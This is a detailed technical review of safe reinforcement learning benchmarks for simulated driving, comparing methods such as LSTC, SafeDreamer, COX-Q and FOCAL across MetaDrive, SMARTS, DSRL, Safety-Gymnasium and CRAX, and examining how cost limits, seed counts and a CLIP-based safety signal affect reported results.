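| LSTC | 91% | 1.31 |

Four other methods designed for safe driving had success rates between 68% and 78% and costs between 3.29 and 14.18. LSTC was the only method to combine a high success rate with a cost below 2.

LSTC's advantage in cost over TRPO-Lagrangian is uncertain. Each figure is an average over ten groups of 20 test episodes. The two methods differ in cost by only 0.26, while each method's cost varied by about 1 between groups. The difference in success rate, 91% against 27%, is much too large to be due to chance in the test episodes. But the groups measure only variation between test drives, not how much the results would change if someone trained LSTC again.

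LSTC also had more information than the algorithms it was compared with. Its checking network learned from time to collision and the other safety rules, while PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian learned from a cost that appears only after something has gone wrong. The comparison does not separate the gain due to the second constraint from the gain due to the extra information.

Further tests on particular kinds of road, with 50 runs for each method, gave more mixed results. On ramps and sharp left turns, LSTC always arrived, with costs of 0.02 and 0.12 respectively. At roundabouts its cost was 0.88, compared with 0.60 for a rival method called EPO. The paper attributes this to LSTC's more cautious driving, because other vehicles ran into it while it waited to give way. MetaDrive's cost does not take fault into account, so these collisions count towards LSTC's total. EPO avoided some collisions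 by leaving its lane, and it completed only 72% of its roundabout trips, compared with 94% for LSTC.

### A perfect arrival rate on one road

*SafeDreamer* reports the highest success rate in MetaDrive among these studies. Its agent learns a model of its surroundings, trains inside that model, and uses a Lagrangian multiplier to penalise predicted cost. After 4 million driving steps, it reached the destination in all ten tests, with a mean cost of 2.2. PPO with reward shaping reached it 72% of the time, with a cost of 14.1.

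The agent received images from the driver's position as well as a list of numbers, which makes the task harder in one respect. It learned, without being explicitly programmed to, to stop when traffic ahead was dense and move on once the road had cleared.

However, SafeDreamer was trained and tested on the same road, with the vehicles' positions randomised at each reset. Li and colleagues' agents looked safer than they were when tested on the roads they had trained on, so this result does not show how SafeDreamer would drive on a new map.

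Ten tests are also very few. An agent with a true arrival rate of 74% would still complete all ten trips about 5% of the time. The result is good evidence that SafeDreamer arrives more often than the PPO agent on this road, but weak evidence that it nearly always arrives.

A cost of 2.2 is also well above the "nearly zero" cost that the paper reports for SafeDreamer in Safety-Gymnasium. It could mean two brief contacts on every trip or one long scrape on one trip in ten. The spread of 0.1 between measurements makes the second less likely, but the paper does not break the cost down by collision.

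### A MetaDrive study without a collision cost

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) used MetaDrive to test IP3O, a safe-learning version of PPO, but did not measure collision cost. Most penalty methods do nothing until the agent exceeds the cost limit, but IP3O gives the agent a small incentive for staying below it, which gradually turns into a penalty as cost rises.

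Hazra and colleagues tested the method with cost limits on robots in Safety-Gymnasium and two other suites. In MetaDrive, they used two scenes with several learning agents: an intersection and a car park, each with ten cars. A car that crashed or left the road dropped out of the episode. In testing, the first crash ended the episode for all cars.

The comparison covered only the total reward of all the cars, and IP3O did about as well as two other methods. Reward partly reflects safety here, because an early crash stops every car from earning more. But fast cars that crash late could earn as much as slow cars that never crash, so the result is weak evidence of whether IP3O would lower the collision cost of a single car among cones and barriers.

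### Learning from recorded drives

Behaviour cloning and CQL did badly in the original baselines, where they learned from only 36,000 steps of human driving. In earlier work, Li's group had trained both on 300,000 steps from an expert PPO agent. CQL reached a success rate of 72% there, and behaviour cloning reached 13%. The larger dataset is one likely reason for the better results, although the driver also differed.

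*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, now a standard set of recordings for this kind of learning. It covers 38 tasks, nine of them in MetaDrive, with 9,000 trajectories for the driving tasks. The names of the driving tasks, such as "easysparse" and "harddense", combine the difficulty of the road with the density of traffic.

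To make the recordings, Liu and colleagues trained agents in the simulators with a range of algorithms and cost limits. To keep the data varied, they then removed trajectories with nearly the same reward and cost. Some of the recorded drives are careful, and others earn a high reward at a high cost, so a learner that imitates only the highest-scoring drives will learn to drive dangerously. The software can also add false records that list a high-cost drive with a low cost and an even higher reward, to test whether bad data harms a method's performance.

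A method that learns from DSRL's recordings causes no collisions in training, but the agents that made those recordings learned by trial and error and collided many times. DSRL therefore tests whether a method can produce a safe final policy from recordings of mixed quality. It does not test safe exploration, though a company with enough recorded driving might not need to explore at all.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result on DSRL. Its method, FOCAL, met the cost limit on every DSRL task evaluated, with rewards that matched or exceeded those of other methods.

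FOCAL first estimates the worst violation that lies ahead of each recorded state. A state is feasible if the car can still avoid any violation, as on an open road. A car a few metres from a barrier and going too fast to stop or swerve is in an infeasible state, even though its cost is still zero. FOCAL adjusts the recorded action to earn more reward in feasible states and to make the coming violation less severe in infeasible ones. Because each state has only one objective, FOCAL needs no multiplier to balance reward against safety. While driving, the trained agent also chooses from a narrower range of actions as it gets closer to a violation.

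Keswani and colleagues designed FOCAL around the safety of individual states, but the DSRL limits apply to the total cost of an episode. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the standard limits for MetaDrive as 10, 20 and 40, which are generous compared with the limit of 1 that Li and colleagues used.

The usual DSRL score divides the cost by the limit and averages the result over the three limits. A method counts as safe if this average is below 1. An agent that ignores the limit and always has a cost of 15 would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875. It would count as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

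Some DSRL driving tasks still show a steep trade-off between reward and cost. *DexDICE* (2026), which presents a method for imitating two kinds of expert, includes a table with eleven entries for the task with medium roads and dense traffic. On the paper's scale, the four entries with returns of 0.85 or more all had costs between 1.77 and 2.03. No entry with a cost below 1 had a return above 0.53.

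### Crashes that end the episode in SMARTS

SMARTS is another driving simulator, with traffic that reacts to the agent's car. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) used it in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* to test COX-Q, an algorithm that builds on SAC and, like SAC, learns from stored experience. When it tries something new, it chooses a direction that should raise reward without raising cost, and it shortens the step if the estimated cost would exceed the limit.

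The agent had to overtake a slow vehicle on a highway, turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, or turn left at a T-junction. It earned one point per metre and 30 for reaching the goal. The penalty was 10 for colliding, leaving the road, driving on the wrong side or leaving the route, and all but the last also ended the episode. The agent had 60 seconds to reach the goal.

Li, Kooij and Spaan first tried letting the episode continue after an unsafe event, as MetaDrive does. A car that left the road could stay there until time ran out, so the stored experience filled up with useless examples and the agent learned poorly. When they gave collisions a higher cost than other violations, the agent drove off the road to avoid the larger cost. Costs based on time to collision sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy. They suspect this is because such measures cover only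 certain kinds of danger. LSTC does well with a similar signal, but uses it as a separate constraint and keeps the original cost.

Each method was trained for 512,000 steps and tested in 2,000 episodes per scenario. In the table, the first number in each cell is the number of test episodes that ended in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side. The second is the number of collisions and road departures during training. CAL and ORAC are other methods that learn from stored experience.

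| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID Lagrangian | 430; 3,697 | 214; 4,969 | 289; 5,513 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 196; 1,570 | 53; 1,755 | 81; 1,965 |
| CAL | 193; 1,544 | 24; 739 | 36; 1,675 |
| ORAC | 100; 3,215 | 19; 3,589 | 33; 3,837 |
| COX-Q | 103; 1,665 | 14; 1,123 | 21; 1,794 |

COX-Q had the safest final policy at both junctions. In overtaking, it was as safe as ORAC, but ORAC ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 episodes, while COX-Q never did. Every method collided more often in overtaking, partly because vehicles in SMARTS change lanes instantly and without signalling.

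CAL had the fewest unsafe events during training in all three scenarios. At the intersection it had 739, about a third fewer than COX-Q. A developer who planned to train on a real road might therefore prefer CAL, though COX-Q would be the choice if only the finished car mattered. Even CAL's figure is high. At a quarter of a second per step, 512,000 steps are about 36 hours of driving, so CAL had roughly 21 unsafe events per hour.

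The cost limit was 0.01 per episode, which permits one unsafe trip in a thousand at a cost of 10 per event. COX-Q had 7 unsafe trips per thousand at the intersection, about 10 at the T-junction and 51 in overtaking, so it exceeded the limit in all three. Li, Kooij and Spaan expected this, as they set the limit close to zero so that the agents would stay above it during training and have to keep reducing cost.

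Each method's SMARTS results come from a single training run because training took so long. The 2,000 test episodes measure those policies well, but another training run might produce a better or worse one. The robot tasks in the same paper used ten seeds. Some differences in the table could be chance even for the policies tested, since two equally safe policies could easily produce counts of 14 and 19 in 2,000 episodes. The large gap between COX-Q and PPO is more convincing, although it also rests on one run of each.

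### Why the scores do not fit in one ranking

The experiments differ in almost every setting that affects the cost.

| Experiment | What adds cost | Cost limit | Roads used in testing | Training runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive baselines | Each step in contact with a vehicle, obstacle, sidewalk or building | 1 | New maps | 5 |
| LSTC | Collisions and leaving the lane | Not stated | 20 new maps | Not stated |
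| SafeDreamer on MetaDrive | Collisions and leaving the road | Not stated | The training road | Not stated |
| DSRL driving tasks | Collisions, leaving the road and speeding | 10, 20 and 40 | Nine tasks | Depends on the paper |
| COX-Q on SMARTS | 10 for each unsafe event | 0.01 | The three training scenarios, with varied starts | 1 |

Li, Kooij and Spaan give SafeDreamer's cost limit in MetaDrive as 0.01, the value they adopted for SMARTS. *SafeDreamer* mentions a limit of 2.0 for its image-based tasks in general. The agent's cost of 2.2 would be 220 times the first limit but only 10% above the second.

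A car that brushes a cone for three steps, later speeds for a while, and then arrives would score differently under each set of rules. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the trip has a cost of 3 and counts as a success. In DSRL, the speeding adds to the cost. Under the SMARTS rules, the trip ends at the cone with a cost of 10 and counts as a failure. No fixed factor can convert one score into another, because the result depends on how long each contact lasts and what the car would have done afterwards.

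Dividing the cost by the limit doesn't make the scores comparable either. CPO had a cost of 1.71 in the original baselines and exceeded its limit, while a DSRL agent with a cost of 9 meets all three of its limits. The DSRL agent looks safer by this measure, but part of its cost may come from speeding, and the two agents might have had the same number of collisions.

Even the same algorithm gets very different scores in different experiments. PPO with reward shaping had a success rate of 21% and a cost of 3.33 in Li and colleagues' experiment, but 72% and 14.1 in SafeDreamer's. SafeDreamer's agent trained for longer, which probably let it drive further and so hit more things. PPO-Lagrangian had 48% and 1.82 in the original baselines, and 63% and 2.56 in the LSTC experiment. Because the tests differed, combining the published numbers in one table would make it look as if PPO had become both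 much better and much more dangerous.

Comparisons within one experiment avoid most of these problems. In the LSTC experiment, adding a Lagrangian multiplier to plain PPO cut the cost by 83%, from 15.25 to 2.56, and lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points. The original baselines show a similar trade-off for SAC, although the size of the reduction depends on the roads and the cost function.

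## Driving tasks in the successors of Safety Gym

Some of the more general suites built after Safety Gym include steerable cars. These cars drive on open floors or walled tracks, without MetaDrive's lanes or reactive traffic. The tasks mostly test steering around hazards, and one is a race.

### Bullet-Safety-Gym's four car tasks

Most frameworks at the time, including Safety Gym, depended on MuJoCo, which was proprietary. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) runs instead on PyBullet, a free physics engine. The licensing problem was already going away, since DeepMind had bought MuJoCo and announced that it would release the source code that year.

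The suite collects tasks from earlier papers and combines four robots with four tasks, for 16 environments. One robot is a four-wheeled car modelled on the MIT RaceCar, a small research vehicle. The policy sets a target wheel speed and a steering angle. In tasks with obstacles, the car also detects them with 24 laser beams, a tenth as many as in MetaDrive. The software rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, as in Safety Gym.

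In the Run task, the car earns reward for driving down an avenue and incurs cost for crossing its boundaries or exceeding a speed limit. In Circle, it drives clockwise around a circle and must stay between two boundary lines. In Gather, it collects green apples and avoids red bombs. Reach is based on Safety Gym's Goal task. According to Tetteh and Fleming, the car's version has eight stationary puddles and one box that moves along a circular path.

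Of the four tasks, Reach is the closest to MetaDrive's scenes with cones and barriers. But its moving box follows a fixed path whatever the car does, so the agent never has to predict how another driver will respond. Run's speed limit is the only thing resembling a traffic rule. None of the tasks has lanes, junctions or a route through a road network.

Gronauer measured safety only at the end of training, whereas Ray and colleagues had counted every unsafe step during training. Gronauer's software could also be used to study safe exploration, but Gronauer put that outside the scope of the work. Gronauer intended policies to be trained in simulation and then transferred to a real robot, and therefore considered failures in the simulator acceptable and even useful for learning.

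The table shows results for the car. The first number in each cell is the return as a share of the return TRPO achieved without any information about cost, and the second is the cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Task | Cost limit | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 25 | 1.00; 5.49 | 0.76; 0.89 | 0.34; 0.97 |
| Gather | 0.2 | 1.00; 4.78 | 0.53; 1.35 | 0.40; 0.82 |
| Reach | 10 | 1.00; 5.66 | 0.02; 0.78 | 0.04; 0.88 |
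| Run | 25 | 1.00; 19.4 | 0.23; 0.87 | 0.21; 1.02 |

In Reach, both constrained methods met the cost limit but earned almost no reward, and their cars still incurred a cost of about 8 or 9 per episode. Per point of reward, they incurred roughly four to seven times as much cost as TRPO, which ignored the hazards altogether. Two other constrained methods did no better, earning at most 4% of TRPO's return. Reach would look like a success in a table that listed only whether each method met its limit.

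CPO met or nearly met the limit in all four car tasks, although it had mostly failed to in Safety Gym. Gronauer attributes the difference to exploration noise, the randomness the algorithm adds to the agent's actions. Gronauer reduced this noise steadily towards zero during training, whereas the Safety Gym experiments kept it constant. This may explain part of the disagreement about CPO, but only for the end of training, when the noise is nearly gone.

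These are also the best results from a search over settings. For each constrained method, Gronauer tried nine combinations of settings with four random seeds each, because no single combination worked well on every task. In the car's Reach task, each run lasted 32 million steps, so the 36 runs for one method took more than a billion steps. A developer who ran the same search on a real car would have to count the collisions in all 36 runs.

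Every algorithm produced constraint violations during training. Gronauer suggests that such methods, which learn only from fresh experience, may be unsuitable for robots that must always satisfy their constraints.

### What Safety-Gymnasium changed

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* replaced Safety Gym's physics engine, MuJoCo, while *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept it and rebuilt the software around it. Safety Gym reached MuJoCo through a separate Python package whose developers stopped supporting it after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium uses MuJoCo directly, so it is easier to install and draws images roughly twice as fast on an ordinary processor. It also fixes one of Safety Gym's distance sensors, which could not detect low-lying objects.

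Safety-Gymnasium also returns cost as a separate value instead of putting it in the info dictionary. In the documentation's code example, each step returns six values: the observation, reward, cost, termination flag, truncation flag and info. This makes the cost harder to overlook, but a program written for the usual five values will not run without a small adapter.

The new suite can give agents camera images, with or without depth. It also has tasks for several agents, but these have little to do with traffic. In the multi-agent tasks that Ji and colleagues tested, the agents control different parts of one body. For example, one agent moves the front legs of a four-legged robot and another moves the back legs. The agents share a reward, but each has its own cost limits.

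### A car that has to steer

The addition most relevant to driving is a robot called Racecar, which also follows the MIT design. Its policy sets the speed of the rear wheels and turns the front wheels by up to 45 degrees either way. Like a real car, but unlike Safety Gym's Car, Racecar can turn only while moving. It may need to start turning well before it reaches a hazard, or to reverse if it turns too late.

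Ji and colleagues tested both robots in Safety Gym's Goal task with a cost limit of 25. Each cell below gives the reward and then the cost.

| Method | Car, level 1 | Racecar, level 1 | Car, level 2 | Racecar, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.57; 58.91 | 11.29; 106.40 | 31.59; 215.74 | 9.61; 158.25 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14.57; 9.84 | 2.90; 12.70 | 0.59; 16.81 | 0.08; 54.40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27.49; 27.28 | 13.40; 19.20 | 3.27; 47.18 | 0.40; 14.30 |
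| CPO | 26.23; 40.71 | 13.30; 64.50 | 3.55; 32.63 | 1.19; 109.85 |

With PPO at level 1, Racecar earned about a third as much reward as Car and incurred nearly twice the cost. Steering is a likely reason, but the robots may also differ in speed and size. With Racecar at the same level, TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than PPO at less than a fifth of the cost, so the agent must have learned to drive around hazards rather than just drive less.

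That ability disappeared on the more crowded floor of level 2. No constrained method in the table earned more than 1.2 points with Racecar. PPO-Lagrangian's reward was close to zero, and its cost was still more than double the limit.

Ji and colleagues found that PID control reduced oscillation overall, but with Car at level 1, the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian did worse than plain PPO on both reward and cost. Its reward was only 1.00 and its cost was 61.71.

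Scores also depend on which implementation of an algorithm the researcher runs. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on the level-1 Goal task with Car. Theirs reached 78% of PPO's reward with a cost 1.63 times the limit, OpenAI's reached 94% with a cost 2.49 times the limit, and Gronauer's reached 46% with a cost 1.25 times the limit. A researcher who took a CPO baseline from one codebase and tested a new method in another could easily mistake a difference in code for a better algorithm.

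### Race and FormulaOne

Safety-Gymnasium has two tasks that look more like driving. In the smaller one, *Race*, the agent must reach a single goal within 500 steps. Levels 1 and 2 have seven hazards, each placed at random within its own small area. These areas alternate between two rows, so the agent has to weave between the hazards. Touching a wall also incurs cost at these levels. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, as it does in MetaDrive.

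FormulaOne is a longer walled track with a sequence of goals. The agent starts at one of seven points on the track, and its first goal is the next point. Safety-Gymnasium's *FormulaOne* lists 200 barriers each for levels 1 and 2, and none for level 0. At level 2, barriers are ten times as likely to appear near the seven points as elsewhere. Touching a wall incurs cost at all three levels, as does touching a barrier at levels 1 and 2. Neither ends the episode, which stops only at the 1,000-step limit.

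A car in FormulaOne starts facing in a random direction, so it may have to turn around before it can make progress. It earns reward for getting closer to the next goal, plus a bonus for reaching it. If the software measures this distance in a straight line, the car loses reward on bends that lead away from the goal, even when it is driving correctly. The documentation warns about this problem in Race, where at level 2 the agent cannot find the best route from the reward alone and has to use the images. In MetaDrive, the car instead earns reward for progress along its lane.

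The distance sensors make FormulaOne even harder for an agent without a camera. The documentation lists their maximum distance as 3, but the seven starting points are all more than 9 units apart. If this setting limits the sensors' range, as it appears to, the agent cannot detect its first goal from where it starts. This may be one reason why none of the policies Tetteh and Fleming tested, which drove using numerical readings, completed a single stage.

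FormulaOne tests whether an agent can follow a track, handle corners and avoid stationary barriers. It has no opponents, lanes or right of way. The walls also partly determine the route, since the car never has to choose an exit at a junction. Ji and colleagues' main comparison covered the older navigation tasks and tasks with a speed limit, but not Race or FormulaOne. The suite's most car-like tasks therefore came without baseline results.

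### Why simulation speed matters

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) addressed a different weakness of these suites, their slow speed. It runs a version of MuJoCo on a graphics processor, which can simulate thousands of copies of a task at once. The learning algorithm runs on the same processor, so the program does not have to keep moving data between processors.

CRAX contains no vehicle task. Its eight robots are a sphere called Point, six walking or running robots and a robot arm. Point can move in any direction, so even the navigation tasks do not test steering. CRAX does show how much computation a reliable comparison needs, and this also applies to driving.

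Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX were compared on the same machine, using three tasks that exist in both suites. Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second. CRAX reached about 340,000 on one task and about a million on the other two, which is 25 to 180 times as fast. Safety-Gymnasium was faster when only a few copies were running, but it ran out of memory with more than 256.

Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps, which takes a little over eight minutes of simulation at a million steps per second and about seven hours at 20,000. They estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks on CRAX, would have taken nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

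They used some of the saved time to measure how many random seeds a comparison needs. They trained every method 20 times on each of the eight easiest tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals for different numbers of runs. With two runs, the average score was uncertain by about 90% in either direction. This fell to 40% with three runs and 22% with five, and further runs reduced it less. On two tasks, three runs happened to give such similar scores that their interval was narrower than the one from all 20, which made the result look more certain than it was.

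Much of the evidence on safe exploration comes from fewer runs than this. Ray and colleagues used three seeds in Safety Gym, Li and colleagues used five in MetaDrive, and the SMARTS driving experiments used one. The percentages may differ for driving, but a modest gap between two methods with three runs each is weak evidence in any of these suites. At 300 steps per second, one copy of MetaDrive would take 19 days to complete 500 million steps, so it would need a large speed-up to match CRAX.

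### Costs that grow with the violation

The suites also differ in how they measure the size of a violation. Ji and colleagues criticised Safety Gym's default cost of 0 or 1 for ignoring how fast a robot knocks a vase away and how many constraints it violates at once. Their own speed-limit tasks nonetheless use a cost of 0 or 1, so an agent receives the same cost for slightly exceeding the limit as for doubling it.

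CRAX uses both forms of cost and has five kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | What incurs cost | Form of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hitting a solid obstacle or entering a hazard area | Fixed for solid obstacles; grows with depth in round areas |
| Velocity | Exceeding a speed limit | Fixed by default |
| Height | Rising above a set height | Grows with the excess |
| Contact | Touching the ground with a restricted leg | Fixed |
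| Boundary | Leaving the permitted area | Fixed |

For a round hazard area, the cost of a step is

$$c = k\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{x}{r}\right),$$

where x is the robot's distance from the centre of the area, r is the area's radius and k is a fixed weight. Suppose the radius is 50 centimetres and the weight is 1. A robot 45 centimetres from the centre has only just crossed the edge, and it incurs a cost of 0.1. At the centre the cost is 1. A binary cost would be 1 in both places.

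The graded cost gives the agent more to learn from because every move towards the edge of a hazard lowers it, whereas a binary cost stays the same until the robot gets out. One of CRAX's walking tasks squares the depth term, so the same shallow step would incur a hundredth of the cost of a step into the centre.

The same cost limit also allows different behavior when the cost is graded. With a limit of 25, a binary cost allows 25 steps per episode just inside the edge, while the graded cost in the example allows 250. Both suites use a limit of 25 in their main experiments, but agents that meet it in different suites have not necessarily behaved equally safely.

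This kind of grading would help less with collisions in MetaDrive, because a car cannot drive deep into a concrete barrier. CRAX itself uses a fixed cost for contact with solid obstacles. Depth would be better suited to measuring how far a car has drifted over a lane marking or onto the grass. For a crash, the speed of impact matters more, which is closer to what Ji and colleagues had in mind with the vase. The graded cost also remains zero until the robot enters the hazard, so it gives no earlier warning than a binary one. Tomilin and colleagues did not train agents on the same task with both forms of cost, so their results do not show how much grading helps.

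### What the faster experiments found

Tomilin and colleagues compared plain PPO with seven methods that take cost into account, using eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds for each. P3O, which increases its penalty while the agent is over the cost limit, most often had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit, in 8 of the 24 cases. FOCOPS, which solves a problem similar to CPO's with simpler calculations, did so in 6. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 96% of cases, more than any other method, but its rewards were often low.

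CRAX's version of the Goal task is the closest to the driving tasks. Each cell gives the reward and then the cost.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6; 100.4 | 30.0; 97.3 | 25.7; 192.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3; 24.9 | 16.7; 7.3 | 7.0; 18.8 |
| P3O | 33.6; 25.2 | 64.1; 23.4 | 56.0; 23.5 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2; 25.1 | 73.3; 24.6 | 63.6; 26.6 |

At levels 2 and 3, P3O and FOCOPS earned about twice PPO's reward or more, with much lower cost. This is surprising if safety requires giving up reward. One possible reason is that these levels add solid obstacles that block the robot, so learning to avoid them also helps it reach more goals. MetaDrive's barriers may have the same effect. But PPO-Lagrangian's reward fell sharply with the same obstacles and cost signal, so the choice of algorithm also mattered.

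Tomilin and colleagues count a method as safe only if its cost is below 25. At level 1, FOCOPS with a cost of 25.1 and PPO with 100.4 therefore both count as unsafe, and the percentages of safe results do not show the difference between them.

The ranking also depends on ordinary settings unrelated to safety. In a task where the robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues reduced how much PPO-based methods may change the policy in one update. The rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put all three ahead of FOCOPS. Their costs stayed close to the limit.

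Unlike Gronauer, Tomilin and colleagues also measured safety during training. For four of the methods, they calculated how far cost exceeded the limit on average over the whole run, as a fraction of the limit. P3O, which most often won at the end of training, had the largest excess on seven of the eight easiest tasks. The PID version of PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit less than the plain version on every task where either did so. This measure is more lenient than Safety Gym's cost rate because it ignores cost below the limit, so an agent that hit something in 24 steps of every episode would score zero.

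Learning from camera images was much harder than learning from numerical readings. On three navigation tasks, every method that Tomilin and colleagues tested earned less reward from images, and the constrained methods did not reliably meet the cost limit. On the other five tasks, no agent learned anything useful from images, even without a constraint. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, so higher resolution might help, but the result is discouraging for tasks like Race that depend on seeing the track.

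## A 2026 test of what a low collision cost shows

Collision costs give no warning before a crash, but a picture taken a second earlier may already show the danger. Tetteh and Fleming tested whether such pictures could provide the missing warning by training agents in MetaDrive, Bullet-Safety-Gym and FormulaOne with an extra signal computed from them. The agents had fewer very high-cost episodes in one MetaDrive setting but more in another. The search for an explanation revealed several ways in which a low collision cost can be misleading.

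### Scores from an image-text model

The signal comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption. Tetteh and Fleming used it without further training. For MetaDrive, they wrote four captions of good driving, such as "the car is making safe forward progress along the road", and four of danger, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". At every fourth step, the software compares a top-down picture of the scene with all eight captions. It averages the match scores within each group and rescales them to between 0 and 1, giving a safe score s⁺ and a danger score s⁻.

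The policy never receives the picture and drives from MetaDrive's usual list of 259 numbers. The scores affect only the training, which otherwise uses PPO-Lagrangian:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + 0.1\,\kappa_t\,s^+_t,\qquad g = (\bar C - d) + 0.01\,(\bar s^- - 0.5).$$

Here r is the ordinary reward and r̃ is the reward the agent trains on. The gate κ is close to 0 when the picture matches both groups of captions equally well, and close to 1 when one group matches clearly better. In the expression for g, C̄ is the mean episode cost in the latest batch, d is the cost limit and s̄⁻ is the mean danger score. The multiplier update uses g in place of the excess C̄ − d, and the collision cost stays the same.

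The danger score had almost no effect on the multiplier. On the hardest level of FormulaOne, the score averaged 0.624, so it added about 0.001 to g, while the gap between cost and limit was typically around 15. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the recorded updates without this term, the multiplier changed by less than 0.0004.

A larger weight would not have produced a warning either, because averaging over a batch of 20,000 steps discards the order of events. Even a perfect detector that turned on one second before every crash would only add a measure of how often crashes happened, which the mean cost already provides. The experiment therefore mainly tests the reward bonus.

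### Fewer catastrophes on Hard, more on Easy

Tetteh and Fleming trained each MetaDrive agent for a million steps with a cost limit of 25. They called an episode a violation if its cost exceeded 25 and a catastrophe if it exceeded 100. Neither a collision nor leaving the road ended an episode, so a car that drove onto the grass and stayed there kept adding cost until the episode reached its 1,000-step limit.

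MetaDrive runs at ten steps per second by default, so a catastrophe means more than ten seconds in contact or off the road. The catastrophe rate therefore mostly measures how often a car gets stuck or lost.

The table compares PPO-Lagrangian with and without the CLIP scores. Each trained policy drove 50 test episodes. The 95% intervals come from resampling whole training runs, because episodes from the same policy tend to be similar.

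| Setting | Map blocks | Traffic density | Runs per method | Without CLIP | With CLIP | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (5.3 to 35.3) |
| Medium | 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to 14.0) |
| Hard | 7 | 0.35 | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) |

On Hard, nine of the ten seeds had a lower catastrophe rate with CLIP. On Easy, all three seeds had a higher rate with CLIP, and Tetteh and Fleming could not find the cause. With only three runs per method, an exact test cannot produce a p-value below 0.05, however large the difference. In Bullet-Safety-Gym's Reach task, the catastrophe rate was 13.2% without CLIP and 12.7% with it, over 1,200 episodes each, which is no detectable change.

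Neither method was safe by the designers' own limit of 25. On Hard, the mean test cost was 150 without CLIP and 105 with it. The mean cost at the end of training was lower, at 41 without CLIP and 44 with it. Training used randomly varied actions and random traffic, while the tests used neither. Small random movements may help a stuck car get free, which would explain part of the gap between training and test costs. The costs at the end of training provide no evidence that CLIP helped with safe exploration in the strict sense.

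### What happened when the runs were repeated

Tetteh and Fleming repeated the CLIP runs by accident. They had meant to test a different gate setting, but the software did not apply it in MetaDrive, so they reran the original configuration with five seeds per setting. This time the catastrophe rates were 25.2% on Easy, 21.2% on Medium and 27.6% on Hard. The Hard result is only 4 percentage points below the 31.6% rate for agents without CLIP.

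Four of the Hard seeds appear in both sets of runs. Averaging their published catastrophe rates gives 23.0% with CLIP in the original runs and 34.5% with CLIP in the repeat, compared with 30.5% without CLIP. On these seeds, CLIP looked helpful in the original runs and slightly harmful in the repeat. The repeat's overall average was lower only because its fifth seed had no catastrophes.

Runs with other captions give the Hard result more support. Ten runs with each of two alternative caption sets had catastrophe rates of 22.2% and 20.4%. However, all these comparisons use the same ten runs without CLIP, so if those ten happened to do badly, CLIP would look good in every comparison. One of the alternative sets had two vague captions, "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation". If captions this general work about as well as specific ones, CLIP is probably not helping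 by recognising particular hazards.

A firmer answer would need more runs. With the spread between seeds that Tetteh and Fleming measured on Hard, ten runs per method leave an uncertainty of about 9 points either way. Reducing that to 5 points would take around 35 runs per method. At the training times they recorded, that is about 370 hours on a GPU.

### Cars that avoid collisions by hardly moving

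On Hard, 28.6% of the CLIP agents' test episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for the agents without CLIP. Agents earn about one point per metre, so the cars in these episodes had usually travelled less than 20 metres. Two training runs accounted for a large share of these episodes.

The CLIP agents had 97 catastrophes in 500 episodes, but 143 of those episodes were inactive in this sense. Without the inactive episodes, the rate is 97 in 357, or 27%, for the CLIP agents and 158 in 474, or 33%, for the agents without CLIP. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 6, which suggests that inactivity could account for about half of the improvement. This is a rough estimate, because nobody knows how the parked cars would have fared if they had driven on.

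The return does not measure progress independently of cost, so its improvement on Hard from −653 to −468 with CLIP is not separate evidence of progress. Across the 36 MetaDrive runs, return and cost had a correlation of −0.995. Tetteh and Fleming take this as a sign that lower cost may reflect less movement. A simpler explanation for the correlation is that MetaDrive's documented code subtracts 5 points from the return at almost every step that adds 1 to the cost. A car stuck against a barrier for 200 steps loses 1,000 points, far more than it could earn by driving a few hundred metres.

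If the runs used these default penalties, adding back 5 points for each unit of cost gives an estimate of the cars' reward on the other steps.

| Setting | Without CLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98 | 129 |
| Medium | 88 | 107 |
| Hard | 96 | 58 |

On Hard, the CLIP agents apparently covered less ground and had fewer catastrophes, while on Easy they covered more ground and had more catastrophes. Medium fits this pattern less well, because the CLIP agents' mean cost there fell from 176 to 130 even though they seem to have driven further.

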